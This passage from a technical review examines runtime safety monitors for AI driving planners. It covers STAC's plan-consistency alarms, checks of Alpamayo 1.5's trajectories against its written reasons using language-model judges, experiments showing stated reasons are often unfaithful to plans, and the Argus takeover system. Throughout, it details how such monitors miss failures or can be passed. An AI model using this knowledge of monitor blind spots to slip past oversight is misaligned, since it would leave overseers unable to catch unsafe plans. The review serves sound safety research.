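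STAC adds up these distances from the start of a task and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Both persistent small disagreements and a few large ones can trigger the alarm. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, which limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs under the same conditions. This threshold does not guarantee a limit on missed failures. On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

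A running sum can work for a robot's short task, but a car would need a different measure, because a taxi drives for hours and the sum would eventually exceed any threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), another robot monitor, uses a moving average, so old disagreements lose influence. It also needs only one sample per step, which reduces computation.

Published tests of STAC up to late 2026 appear to cover only robots. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used it as a baseline, with 128 samples per step on a simple pushing task and 32 on harder ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that STAC works poorly when the set of reasonable actions depends on what the robot observes. This suggests STAC may also work poorly in driving, where a gap in oncoming traffic can suddenly make passing the van reasonable. It could be tested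 directly on driving models that sample trajectories, such as Alpamayo 1.5.

### Steady mistakes and sudden corrections

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its planner misses a pedestrian 40 m ahead in the first frame and every frame after it. Each new plan continues along the same line at the same speed, so it matches the previous plan exactly after correcting for the car's movement. The distance between consecutive plans stays at zero for 2.7 seconds, until the car hits the pedestrian.

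Agia and colleagues tested STAC in conditions where a robot mostly failed while acting consistently, and it detected only 44% of failures. They added a second monitor, a vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot was making progress, and together the two monitors detected 93%. The second monitor would be hard to use in a car because GPT-4o, one of the two models they used, took 14 seconds on average to answer, and a car at 15 m/s travels 210 m in that time.

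Driving models often fail to respond to hazards. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edited hazards into driving scenes and compared seven models' plans before and after. The best model produced a plan that respected the hazard in 21% of cases, and DrivoR did so in 5%. The model whose plans changed most was not the safest, so a change of plan does not necessarily mean the model responded well.

The opposite problem is a false alarm, which can occur when a child runs out from behind a parked van. The old plan continued at 15 m/s because the child was hidden, and the new plan brakes at 6 m/s². These are the two plans in the first table, so the monitor measures a distance of 3.5 m between them and may raise an alarm even though the planner has reacted correctly. Kuhn acknowledges that suddenly appearing objects can also make plans disagree during successful driving.

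The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. If the car brakes, the alarm does little harm, because the new plan already included braking. If the car keeps to the previous plan, it continues towards the child.

A monitor can partly separate the two situations by waiting. Once the planner has detected the child, each later plan continues to brake, so the disagreement lasts for a single step. If the planner detects a pedestrian in one frame and loses them in the next, its plans keep switching between braking and driving on, and the disagreement persists. *VLA-FAIL* smooths its score because occasional replanning also occurs in successful runs. The delay matters less for a model that replans every 100 ms, a typical interval according to *Drive the Thoughts*, because the car drives only a small part of a bad plan before the next one replaces it. Even so, waiting five steps at that rate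 takes half a second, during which a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m.

### How smoothing weakens the signal

Sudden changes in the planned trajectory produce jerky steering and braking, so developers have good reason to make plans steadier. Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, filtered recordings of expert driving and used the results as extra training targets. On 100 short simulated routes, the model's driving score rose by 28%, collisions per kilometre fell by 62%, and its trajectories varied less.

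Whether such training harms a monitor depends on which changes it removes. Suppose successive plans normally differ by 0.5 m, and by 2 m when a failure is approaching. If training halves both distances, a monitor with half the old threshold works just as well. If training removes only the harmless variation, the monitor improves. But a penalty on the squared distance between plans penalizes a 2 m change 16 times as much as a 0.5 m change, so it pushes hardest against the large changes that the monitor relies on. Successive plans may then differ little before a failure, even though the planner is no better at handling the situation.

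Heavy smoothing can also delay a correct reaction. Suppose a car replans every half second and each time follows the average of its old and new plans. When the child appears, the car first brakes at 3 m/s², then at 4.5 m/s², and approaches 6 m/s² only gradually. It needs about 25 m to stop instead of 19 m.

Newer methods try to smooth selectively. Kim and Kong's filter allows faster changes when the recording contains a hazard. *Not All History Helps* (2026) adjusts the influence of earlier plans when traffic requires a change of speed. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ignores earlier plans made under a different navigation command and gives less weight to those far from the new plan. Its average collision rate over six seconds was 15.6% lower than MomAD's.

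A planner can drive better while its successive plans become less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), adding scored alternative trajectories to the training data raised a planner's score on difficult NAVSIM scenes from 50.8 to 56.1. Its score for consistency between successive plans, measured on simulated continuations of those scenes, fell from 70.6 to 32.3. A monitor using a threshold set for the old planner would probably have raised many more alarms about the better one. Engineers therefore need to reset the threshold whenever they retrain the model.

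They can also avoid some of the loss by comparing plans before any smoothing done while the car drives. MomADv2 already stores its candidate trajectories as they were before it corrected them using earlier plans, so that errors don't build up in its memory. A monitor could compare those candidates while the car drives the smoothed plan. This doesn't help when the smoothing took place in training, because the model then produces no unsmoothed plan.

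## Alpamayo 1.5: checking the trajectory against the model's stated reasons

If a VLA model writes a reason for each trajectory, a monitor can compare the trajectory with that reason as well as with earlier plans. *Drive the Thoughts* tests this check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, using the model's stated reason as the only specification.

### How the model produces a reason and a trajectory

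At each planning step, Alpamayo 1.5 receives recent camera images and data on the car's own motion. A vision-language model first writes a single sentence, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." A second network, the action head, then generates 64 future positions a tenth of a second apart, covering the next 6.4 seconds. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) explains that the action head starts from random noise and refines it step by step, using internal features of the images and the sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the trajectory, but the action head could also rely on the images instead.

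NVIDIA designed the training data to connect the model's stated reasons to its trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an earlier version, criticises older datasets for including reasons that merely describe the scene or cite events that had not happened yet. In NVIDIA's data, each reason is tied to an explicit driving decision and mentions only the factors that motivate it. The reasons are also easier to check because most state a definite manoeuvre.

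### When a reason is usable

Suppose the model misses the pedestrian 40 m ahead, writes "keep lane since the road is clear" and plans to continue at 15 m/s. The reason and the trajectory agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. *Drive the Thoughts* therefore treats a reason as a usable specification only if it meets three conditions:

- **Grounded in the scene:** everything the reason cites to justify the manoeuvre is accurate and visible in the camera images. If the reason mentions a red light, the relevant light must be red.
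- **Safe:** the manoeuvre would not make a collision unavoidable, put others at significant risk, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law.
- **Coherent:** the cited facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre. Moving into a merging vehicle's lane, for example, does not follow from the aim of yielding to it.

The researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories. They chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scene and decision, so the results don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary driving. Two of the researchers judged the reasons from the camera footage without looking at the trajectories. They labelled 20 pairs together as practice, and then one of them labelled the rest. The other independently labelled ten of these and agreed on nine.

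They found 100 of the 150 reasons usable. Of the 50 failures, 43 involved poor grounding, 7 an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 poor coherence. Six reasons failed two conditions. In one example, the model's stated reason was to keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane.

| Decision in the reason | Usable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keep to a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
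| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The rows overlap because a single reason can include both a speed decision and a steering decision. Reasons were least reliable for manoeuvres that depend on judging gaps, lanes or other traffic, where a mistake can easily cause a collision.

A car would need to screen the reasons automatically, and the screening system would have to detect vehicles itself to check a claim that one is directly ahead. Most failures involved this kind of claim, so written reasons don't remove the need for a separate source of perception.

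### Comparing a sentence with 64 positions

The researchers labelled 26 of the 100 pairs with usable reasons as inconsistent, meaning the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it substantially. They then built three monitors to find these pairs automatically.

The first monitor converts both the stated reason and the trajectory into standard action labels, such as "stop" or "turn left". It uses a dictionary of 200 phrases for the reason and thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature for the trajectory. It raises an alarm unless every action in the reason also appears in the trajectory, in the same order.

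The second monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge reads the reason and a simplified trajectory that gives the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. It scores their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The judge handles varied wording better than the dictionary does, but it has no information about the shape of the road.

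The third monitor uses a detailed map to find the lane that best fits the trajectory, and shows the judge how far the car will be from the lane's centre at each moment. In one case, the stated reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, while the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bent to the right, and within the lane the car moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. This matched the stated reason, although the two seem contradictory without the map.

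The study measures accuracy with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed contradictions:

F1 = 2C / (2C + F + M),

where C is the number of correct alarms, F the number of false alarms and M the number of missed contradictions. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Judge | Raw positions: caught (of 26) / false alarms (of 74) | F1 | With lane information: caught / false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
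| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 / 28 | 0.58 | 23 / 16 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 / 16 | 0.62 | 21 / 7 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 / 15 | 0.61 | 21 / 4 | 0.82 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 / 28 | 0.56 | 23 / 22 | 0.65 |

Lane information raised F1 from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mainly by reducing false alarms. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new information, so the gain reflects both changes. With lane information, the small model Qwen3.5-4B did better than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. Label matching caught only 9 contradictions and raised 13 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.38, which is lower than the 0.41 a monitor would score by flagging every pair.

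None of the monitors receives the positions of other road users. This makes "keep distance" hard to check, and Qwen3.5-4B raised a false alarm on one such pair because the car accelerated slightly. A missed alarm could be more dangerous. Suppose the stated reason is "stop for the pedestrian", the pedestrian is 40 m ahead, and the trajectory brakes from 15 m/s at 2.5 m/s². The car stops after 45 m, within the 6.4 seconds that the plan covers. A judge would find that the car stops as stated, although the trajectory passes through the pedestrian's position.

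Speed is also a problem because the simulated car replans ten times a second. When given lane information, DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan, in which time a car at 15 m/s travels 56 m. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds but had the lowest F1 of the four judges. A monitor might not need to check every plan, because successive plans overlap, but the researchers did not test how often it would need to.

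### How many dangerous plans the check finds

The researchers also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. For the 100 pairs with usable reasons, they found:

| | Unsafe trajectory | Safe trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the reason | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Consistent with the reason | 2 | 72 | 74 |

A monitor that detected inconsistency perfectly would raise 26 alarms, catching 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and interrupting 19 safe ones. Inconsistency is a useful warning, since 27% of inconsistent plans were unsafe compared with 3% of consistent ones, but most inconsistent plans were safe. The third monitor, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, nearly matched this perfect detector, catching the same 7 unsafe plans with 18 false alarms.

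These figures come from very few unsafe plans. Even if the sample had been random, 7 out of 9 would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 45% to 94%.

They also leave out the pairs with unusable reasons. The full set of 150 pairs included 17 unsafe trajectories, so 8 of the unsafe trajectories came with reasons that the researchers had already excluded. If a car also raised an alarm for every unusable reason, perfect screening and perfect consistency checking would together catch 15 of the 17 unsafe trajectories, but they would raise 76 alarms, covering about half the trajectories in this sample.

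To get more dangerous examples, the researchers searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 further pairs with a usable reason and an unsafe trajectory. In ten of them, the trajectory was inconsistent with the reason. The judges flagged between 7 and 10 of the 15, and lane information made no clear difference. The labels were less certain here. Before discussion, a second person agreed with 13 of 19 judgements about whether a reason was usable, and with 14 of 18 about consistency.

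When the monitor using Qwen3.5-4B and lane information had to flag two successive plans before raising an alarm, its precision rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of contradictions it caught fell from 88% to 60%. This stricter setting suits a disruptive response such as an emergency stop.

*Drive the Thoughts* tested its alarms only on recorded pairs, so it can't show whether acting on them would make driving safer. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler monitor in closed loop on LMDrive, another VLA model, with a discouraging result. The monitor was supposed to intervene when the car's direction conflicted with its intended route, and it also limited the control commands. It never detected a conflict, but when LMDrive received more informative text about its surroundings, the limits cut short evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score.

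### Whether the reason shapes the plan

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led the model to its plan. A monitor can use a contradiction between the reason and the plan even when the reason is unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more when there is no contradiction. If the action head follows the reason, a false reason can produce a matching bad plan. If the action head ignores the reason, the plan and the reason may agree only because both depend on the same images.

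Nguyen and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason affects its planned trajectory by replacing the reason with their own text and leaving all other inputs unchanged. When they reinserted the model's original reason, the plan stayed practically unchanged, so the procedure itself had no noticeable effect. On an empty simulated road, a false reason about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m on average. A reason to accelerate on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m. These changes added up when the car drove. With a false reason about a stationary car at every step, it covered 20 m less in 5.9 seconds.

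The group then placed obstacles in the simulated road and gave the model the false reason that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false reason, but with it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. A stopped car filling the lane was obvious enough that the false reason had no effect. In the runs that ended in a crash, the plan matched the false reason, so a consistency monitor would probably not have raised an alarm.

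The simulator, CARLA, probably exaggerates the influence of the stated reason. Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so it may recognise simulated obstacles less well and rely more on the reason. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit, but expect their direction to be the same on real roads.

ORION, another driving VLA, gave the opposite result. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched its plan in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the stated reason was still to slow down when the car was already crawling. The higher agreement makes ORION's reasons look more faithful than they are, because its plans respond to the text but not to its meaning. False reasons about a pedestrian or a red light made ORION drive faster.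 Another text did make it brake, but the effect was just as strong after the researchers shuffled the words, and almost twice as strong when the text consisted only of the word "depicts".

Real driving recordings suggest a weaker link between Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons and its trajectory than the simulator does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared changing the decision in a reason with rewording the reason without changing its meaning. Changing the decision moved the trajectory by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 m more than rewording did. This difference was 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

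Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. They judged direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, apparently without correcting for the shape of the road. At 15 m/s, a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m moves that point about 9 m sideways, far more than a nudge around a parked car does. The result therefore probably understates agreement. The judges in *Drive the Thoughts* raised false alarms for the same reason when they had no lane information.

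In a smaller test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for the same scene, and the trajectory did not change. The test used only one scene, so it shows that the trajectory can stay the same when the reason changes, but not how often this happens. The result is compatible with the simulator tests, in which the reason's influence depended on how obvious the obstacle was.

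### When the reason changes with the images

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, studied the link between reason and trajectory by running Alpamayo-R1 on images from 1,996 recorded scenes, both clean and with noise, fog, darkness or glare added. When the reason changed, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far on average as when the reason stayed the same (21.8 m compared with 4.1 m). The paper's formula combines the shifts at all 64 trajectory positions, so these distances correspond to typical shifts of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m per position.

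A changed reason could therefore serve as an alarm. It caught 65% of large trajectory shifts, with a precision of 83% and false alarms in 10% of the other cases. But 44% of all trajectories in the test had shifted by more than the threshold. If only 1% shifted that much on ordinary roads, the same rates would give a precision of about 6%. The alarm also needs the reason that the model would have given for clean images, which a car driving through fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the reasons for successive frames instead, though they have not tested this.

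The paper describes the relationship as a correlation, since fog may affect the reason and the trajectory separately. The stated reasons also did not indicate that the images were poor. In one case, the reason changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to continuing to drive because nothing needed attention. If the trajectory then continued at full speed, it would match the new reason and pass a consistency check.

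### Models that plan from text about the car's own motion

Some VLA models seem to make little use of either their reasons or their cameras. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. The models received images and text priors, which gave the car's speed, past path and navigation goal. The group then retrained the models with one kind of input or output removed at a time.

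| Version of the model based on Qwen2.5-VL | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text priors and written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Text priors only, without reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, without text priors | 54.6 | 79.2 |

The second version had no view of the road, yet it scored as well as the first. It used the same shortcut that lets small networks without cameras do well on nuScenes. Even in the closed-loop test, other road users did not react to the car. Replacing the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one also hardly changed its scores.

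Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path in the text, so that a car that had moved left appeared to have moved right. The plans switched direction too. In every case they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction. The reasoning was unfaithful because it did not determine the plan, but a consistency monitor could have used it to catch the mistake.

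This kind of monitor therefore works best when the stated reason is correct but the plan contradicts it. Training a model to follow its reasons more closely removes some of these contradictions, but it also makes false reasons affect the model's plans more. According to Nguyen and colleagues, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to strengthen the agreement between reasons and plans in Alpamayo 1.5, and false reasons affected its plans several times as strongly as they affected Alpamayo-R1's.

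Rewarding agreement alone can also fail to make the reasons more accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. As *Drive the Thoughts* reports, people who evaluated Alpamayo models for that study found that reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The study's training method therefore checks every step of the reasoning, starting with whether the model described the scene correctly.

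## Argus: checking plans against surrounding traffic and taking over control

A driving model that has missed a pedestrian can still pass checks on its stated reasons or successive plans. To catch that mistake, a monitor needs its own description of the scene. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, built at Fudan University. Argus calculates whether the planned trajectory will cross the predicted paths of surrounding traffic, whereas RiskMonitor learns from examples which plans lead to collisions. Argus can also hand the car to a rule-based driver until the danger has passed.

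The group tested Argus on three planners: UniAD, VAD and TCP, an older model that outputs a trajectory and control commands but no object list. For all three, Argus gets its scene description from BEVFormer, a separate network that combines images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, so Argus doesn't need the objects that UniAD and VAD decode. BEVFormer depends on cameras, as the planners do, so low sun could hide a pedestrian from both (a common-cause failure).

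### Predicting three seconds of traffic

BEVFormer gives the position, heading, speed and size of each road user. Argus predicts where they will be in each of the next 60 frames, which cover three seconds. For vehicles, including its own car, it uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a

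Here x and y are the vehicle's position, θ its heading, v its speed, δ its steering angle, L its length and a its acceleration. At 15 m/s, a steering angle of 2° turns a 4 m car at about 7.5° per second. Argus takes its own car's steering and acceleration from the planned trajectory, and estimates those of other vehicles from changes in heading and speed between two frames.

These estimates are very sensitive to noise. If the error in a vehicle's measured speed changes by 0.1 m/s between frames, which are 0.05 seconds apart, Argus calculates a false acceleration of 2 m/s². After three seconds, the vehicle's predicted position would be off by 9 m.

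Argus assumes that pedestrians keep a constant speed and direction, although real pedestrians often stop or turn. *TransFuser* (2022) uses a similarly simple forecast in CARLA, the simulator behind both of Argus's benchmarks, and explains that it works well because pedestrians there move in simple patterns.

To allow for errors, Argus enlarges the box around each road user. Over the three seconds, its own car's box grows steadily to 130% of its original size, and other vehicles' boxes grow to 200%. Another vehicle 4.5 m long therefore gains 2.25 m at each end. According to the *Argus* project page, BEVFormer's average speed error in the simulator was 0.81 m/s, or 2.4 m after three seconds, so the margin roughly covers an average error. Pedestrians' boxes are 50% larger throughout, which adds about 12 cm on each side of a person half a metre wide, less than BEVFormer's average position error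 of 37 cm.

Argus then tests whether its own car's box overlaps any other box in the same frame by checking whether a straight line can separate the two. It finds the earliest overlap and records an alarm if this predicted collision is no later than the one it predicted in the previous frame. If the planner starts to brake harder, the predicted collision moves later and Argus records no alarm, which gives the planner a chance to deal with the hazard itself. However, a planner that brakes slightly harder in every frame, but never hard enough to avoid the collision, could delay the alarm.

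Argus treats stop signs and red lights as virtual boxes on the road and records an alarm if the car would pass through one without stopping. It also records an alarm when the car has practically stopped anywhere else, because the planner may be stuck.

### From alarms to a takeover

Argus stores its collision results in a buffer, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. Each new result replaces the oldest. In the setting that worked best for UniAD, the buffer holds five results and a takeover requires four alarms. Wang and colleagues write that the number of alarms must exceed this threshold, but they also test a threshold of five with a five-entry buffer, so reaching the threshold is evidently enough.

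Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s when BEVFormer first detects a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead of its front bumper, and the planner keeps the same speed. For a 4 m car and a pedestrian half a metre wide, the enlarged boxes first overlap 53 frames later, or after 2.65 seconds. One frame later, the overlap is 52 frames away, so the predicted moment of collision hasn't changed and Argus records another alarm. If the first detection also counts as an alarm, the buffer fills as follows:

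| Time since first detection | Distance left | Buffer | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 0 0 0 0 1 | Planner |
| 0.05 s | 39.25 m | 0 0 0 1 1 | Planner |
| 0.10 s | 38.5 m | 0 0 1 1 1 | Planner |
| 0.15 s | 37.75 m | 0 1 1 1 1 | Rule-based driver |

The car has moved 2.25 m since the first alarm and can still stop easily, because it needs only 19 m. If BEVFormer had falsely detected a pedestrian for only two frames, the planner would have stayed in control. With a threshold of one, the first false detection would have caused a takeover.

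Wang and colleagues tried several settings with UniAD on ten Bench2Drive routes. The delays in this table assume an alarm in every frame:

| Alarms needed | Shortest delay | Necessary takeovers | Violations with a takeover beforehand | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 s | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.05 s | 40% | 100% | 72.4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.10 s | 50% | 100% | 80.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.15 s | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
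| 5 of 5 | 0.20 s | 57% | 67% | 68.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.35 s | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

Requiring more alarms reduced false takeovers up to a point, after which Argus began to miss violations. Gaps in detection are a more likely cause of most of those misses than the extra delay, which is too short to explain them. If BEVFormer fails to detect a pedestrian in every fifth frame, Argus can still collect four alarms in five frames but can't collect all five. The percentages are probably based on a handful of events, so small differences between settings mean little.

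Box size involves a similar trade-off. When the boxes were not enlarged, takeovers preceded only 67% of violations on these routes. With larger-than-standard margins, takeovers preceded all violations, but only 43% of takeovers were necessary.

### The rule-based driver and the return of control

The rule-based driver starts with a smooth curve from the car to the next navigation point. If an obstacle blocks the curve, the driver searches a grid of 1 m cells for a way around it.

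Argus sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula from traffic research that slows a car according to its distance from the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. It applies the formula to stop signals and anything the car might hit, including crossing pedestrians, then uses the lowest resulting speed.

The planner keeps producing trajectories during a takeover, and Argus keeps checking them. Control returns to the planner after 20 successive frames without an alarm, so a takeover lasts at least one second. If the car has stopped for a pedestrian and the planner's trajectories still run through them, the alarms continue and the rule-based driver stays in control. When Wang and colleagues shortened the wait from 20 frames to ten, UniAD's score on the ten routes fell from 83.6 to 75.2. A wait of 40 frames gave 79.7. Li and colleagues used a similar rule in *Causal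 Scene Narration*, with a minimum takeover of 20 simulation steps.

The quality of the rule-based driver matters as much as the alarms. With a basic version that followed only the vehicle ahead and couldn't plan detours, UniAD with Argus scored 52.9 on the ten routes. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4 for UniAD alone on the same routes. The tests were run separately, but the comparison suggests that takeovers brought little or no benefit until the replacement driver could respond to more than the vehicle ahead.

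### Where the 150% comes from

In the main test, all three planners drove two sets of simulated routes, with results averaged over five runs of each. One set has 220 Bench2Drive routes, each about 150 m long with one hazard. The other has 20 CARLA Leaderboard routes, each about 12 km long with around 90 hazards.

The main measure is the driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation. The group ran every planner without Argus, with Argus using BEVFormer, and with Argus using exact information from the simulator:

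| Planner and routes | Alone | Argus with cameras | Argus with exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, short routes | 39.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| UniAD, short routes | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| VAD, short routes | 43.3 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| TCP, long routes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 2.03 |
| UniAD, long routes | 0.50 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| VAD, long routes | 0.37 | 1.60 | 2.09 |

Wang and colleagues report that Argus raised the driving score by 150.30% on average. This figure is for the camera version and is the mean of a 53.88% gain on the short routes and a 246.72% gain on the long ones.

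The long routes dominate the average percentage gain because the planners scored so close to zero on them without Argus. VAD's score rose by 332% on the long routes, but only by 1.2 points out of 100. On the short routes, it rose by 55%, or 23.7 points. VAD covered an average of 0.9% of the long routes without Argus, about 110 m of 12 km, and about 740 m with it. No planner completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus. The gain of around 23 points on the short routes is a much better summary of what Argus achieved.

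The group's figure of 64.38% of violations prevented is also an average of percentages. It weights vehicle collisions, ignored stop signals and stalls equally on each set of routes, although collisions are far more common than ignored stop signals. On the short routes, collisions per kilometre fell by 51%, ignored stop signals by 51% and stalls by 75%. On the long routes, they fell by 66%, 65% and 77%. Even with Argus, UniAD still had 4.9 collisions per kilometre on the short routes, where it meets a hazard about every 150 m.

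### What the F3 score rewards

To measure the takeover decisions, the group counted a takeover as necessary if a violation followed within three seconds. With cameras, 63.9% of takeovers were necessary (the precision), and a takeover preceded 94.2% of violations (the recall). The F3 score combines the two but gives much more weight to recall:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R) = 10C / (10C + 9M + F),

where P is precision, R is recall, C is the number of necessary takeovers, M the number of missed violations and F the number of unnecessary takeovers. A missed violation counts nine times as much as an unnecessary takeover. Argus's average F3 score was 0.899. The corresponding F1 score would be about 0.76.

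Recall deserves more weight because a missed collision is usually worse than an unnecessary takeover. But F3 can make an oversensitive monitor look good. In the setting where a single alarm caused a takeover, 70% of takeovers were unnecessary, yet the F3 score was 0.811. As with RiskMonitor, precision would be lower on ordinary roads.

Another problem with the definition of a necessary takeover is that a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have shown it was necessary. The count makes sense if Argus only recorded its decisions while the planner kept driving, but if Argus took control, its successful takeovers would count as false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't say which setup they used.

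### How much perception errors matter

Each planner drove the same routes with both versions of Argus and used its normal sensor inputs both times. Comparing the versions therefore isolates the effect of errors in Argus's scene description.

On the short routes, exact information raised the driving score by a further 4.5 to 7.3 points. It also raised the success rate, the share of routes completed in time without a violation, by an average of 8.0 points. Wang and colleagues report 4.02 points because they include the long routes in the average, where every success rate was zero.

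Perception errors mattered most for overtaking. Without Argus, TCP and VAD each succeeded on 20% of the overtaking routes, and Argus with cameras didn't improve either result. When Argus had exact information, TCP reached 33% and VAD 44%. Exact information also eliminated every stop-signal violation.

Collisions depended less on perception. On the short routes, exact information reduced UniAD's collisions from 4.9 to 3.9 per kilometre, and all three planners still had about four. Most of the remaining collisions must therefore have other causes, such as wrong forecasts, late takeovers or other vehicles driving into the car. Forecasts could still be wrong because the simulator supplied exact current positions, but Argus had to predict future ones. The paper includes a formal safety guarantee, but it assumes accurate perception and dynamics.

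*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a later system that also checks plans with a separate detector and can propose alternative manoeuvres. With the planner SparseDriveV2, replacing the detector's output with exact information about the scene raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%.

Tests with exact information show how well the takeover logic works when the scene description is right, but they show very little about a real car, which never has an exact description. The camera runs are more relevant, though they measure BEVFormer's errors only on simulated images. Those images were not easier in every respect, since BEVFormer's average speed error in the simulator was about twice the 0.378 m/s that *BEVFormer* (2022) reports for real recordings. But a real street can also cause errors that these tests do not measure, for example when dirt covers a lens or someone carries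 a large sheet of glass across the road.

### Obstacles to using Argus in a real car

Argus is probably too slow for a real car in its tested form. Checking one frame took 365 ms on average, almost all of it for BEVFormer. The group considers this fast enough because UniAD needs 535 ms per frame. But CARLA benchmarks normally pause the simulated traffic while the software computes, so four successive alarms can arrive within 0.15 seconds of simulated time. On the road, four checks on the same hardware would take 1.46 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would travel 22 m in that time. It would then be 18 m from the pedestrian but need 19 m to stop. Faster hardware or a smaller network could solve this.

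The rule-based driver also relies on unrealistic brakes. The intelligent driver model aims to keep a distance of

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)),

where s₀ is a minimum distance, T a time interval, Δv the difference in speed, a the maximum acceleration and b the comfortable braking rate. Wang and colleagues set a to 11 m/s² and b to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can deliver. With their values of 4 m for s₀ and 0.25 seconds for T, the desired distance from a stationary pedestrian at 15 m/s is 15.3 m, less than the 19 m the car needs to stop. A real car would need gentler settings, which would make it brake earlier.

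Speeds in the simulator also seem to have been low. In the group's examples of two collisions and a missed stop sign, UniAD was travelling at about 5 m/s. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 2 m, so a late takeover can still prevent a collision.

The planners used to test Argus were also weak, which left room for improvement. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often overrides UniAD's steering and steers towards the next point on the route. When they turned this off, UniAD's score on the ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6. On the full set of short routes, the newer planners SparseDriveV2 and TFv6 scored 87.2 and 94.5 without Argus, well above UniAD's 75.9 with Argus and exact information.

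Some of Argus's improvement may simply come from replacing a weak planner with a better, rule-based driver. Wang and colleagues don't report how much of the distance that driver covered, or how it would score if it drove the whole route.

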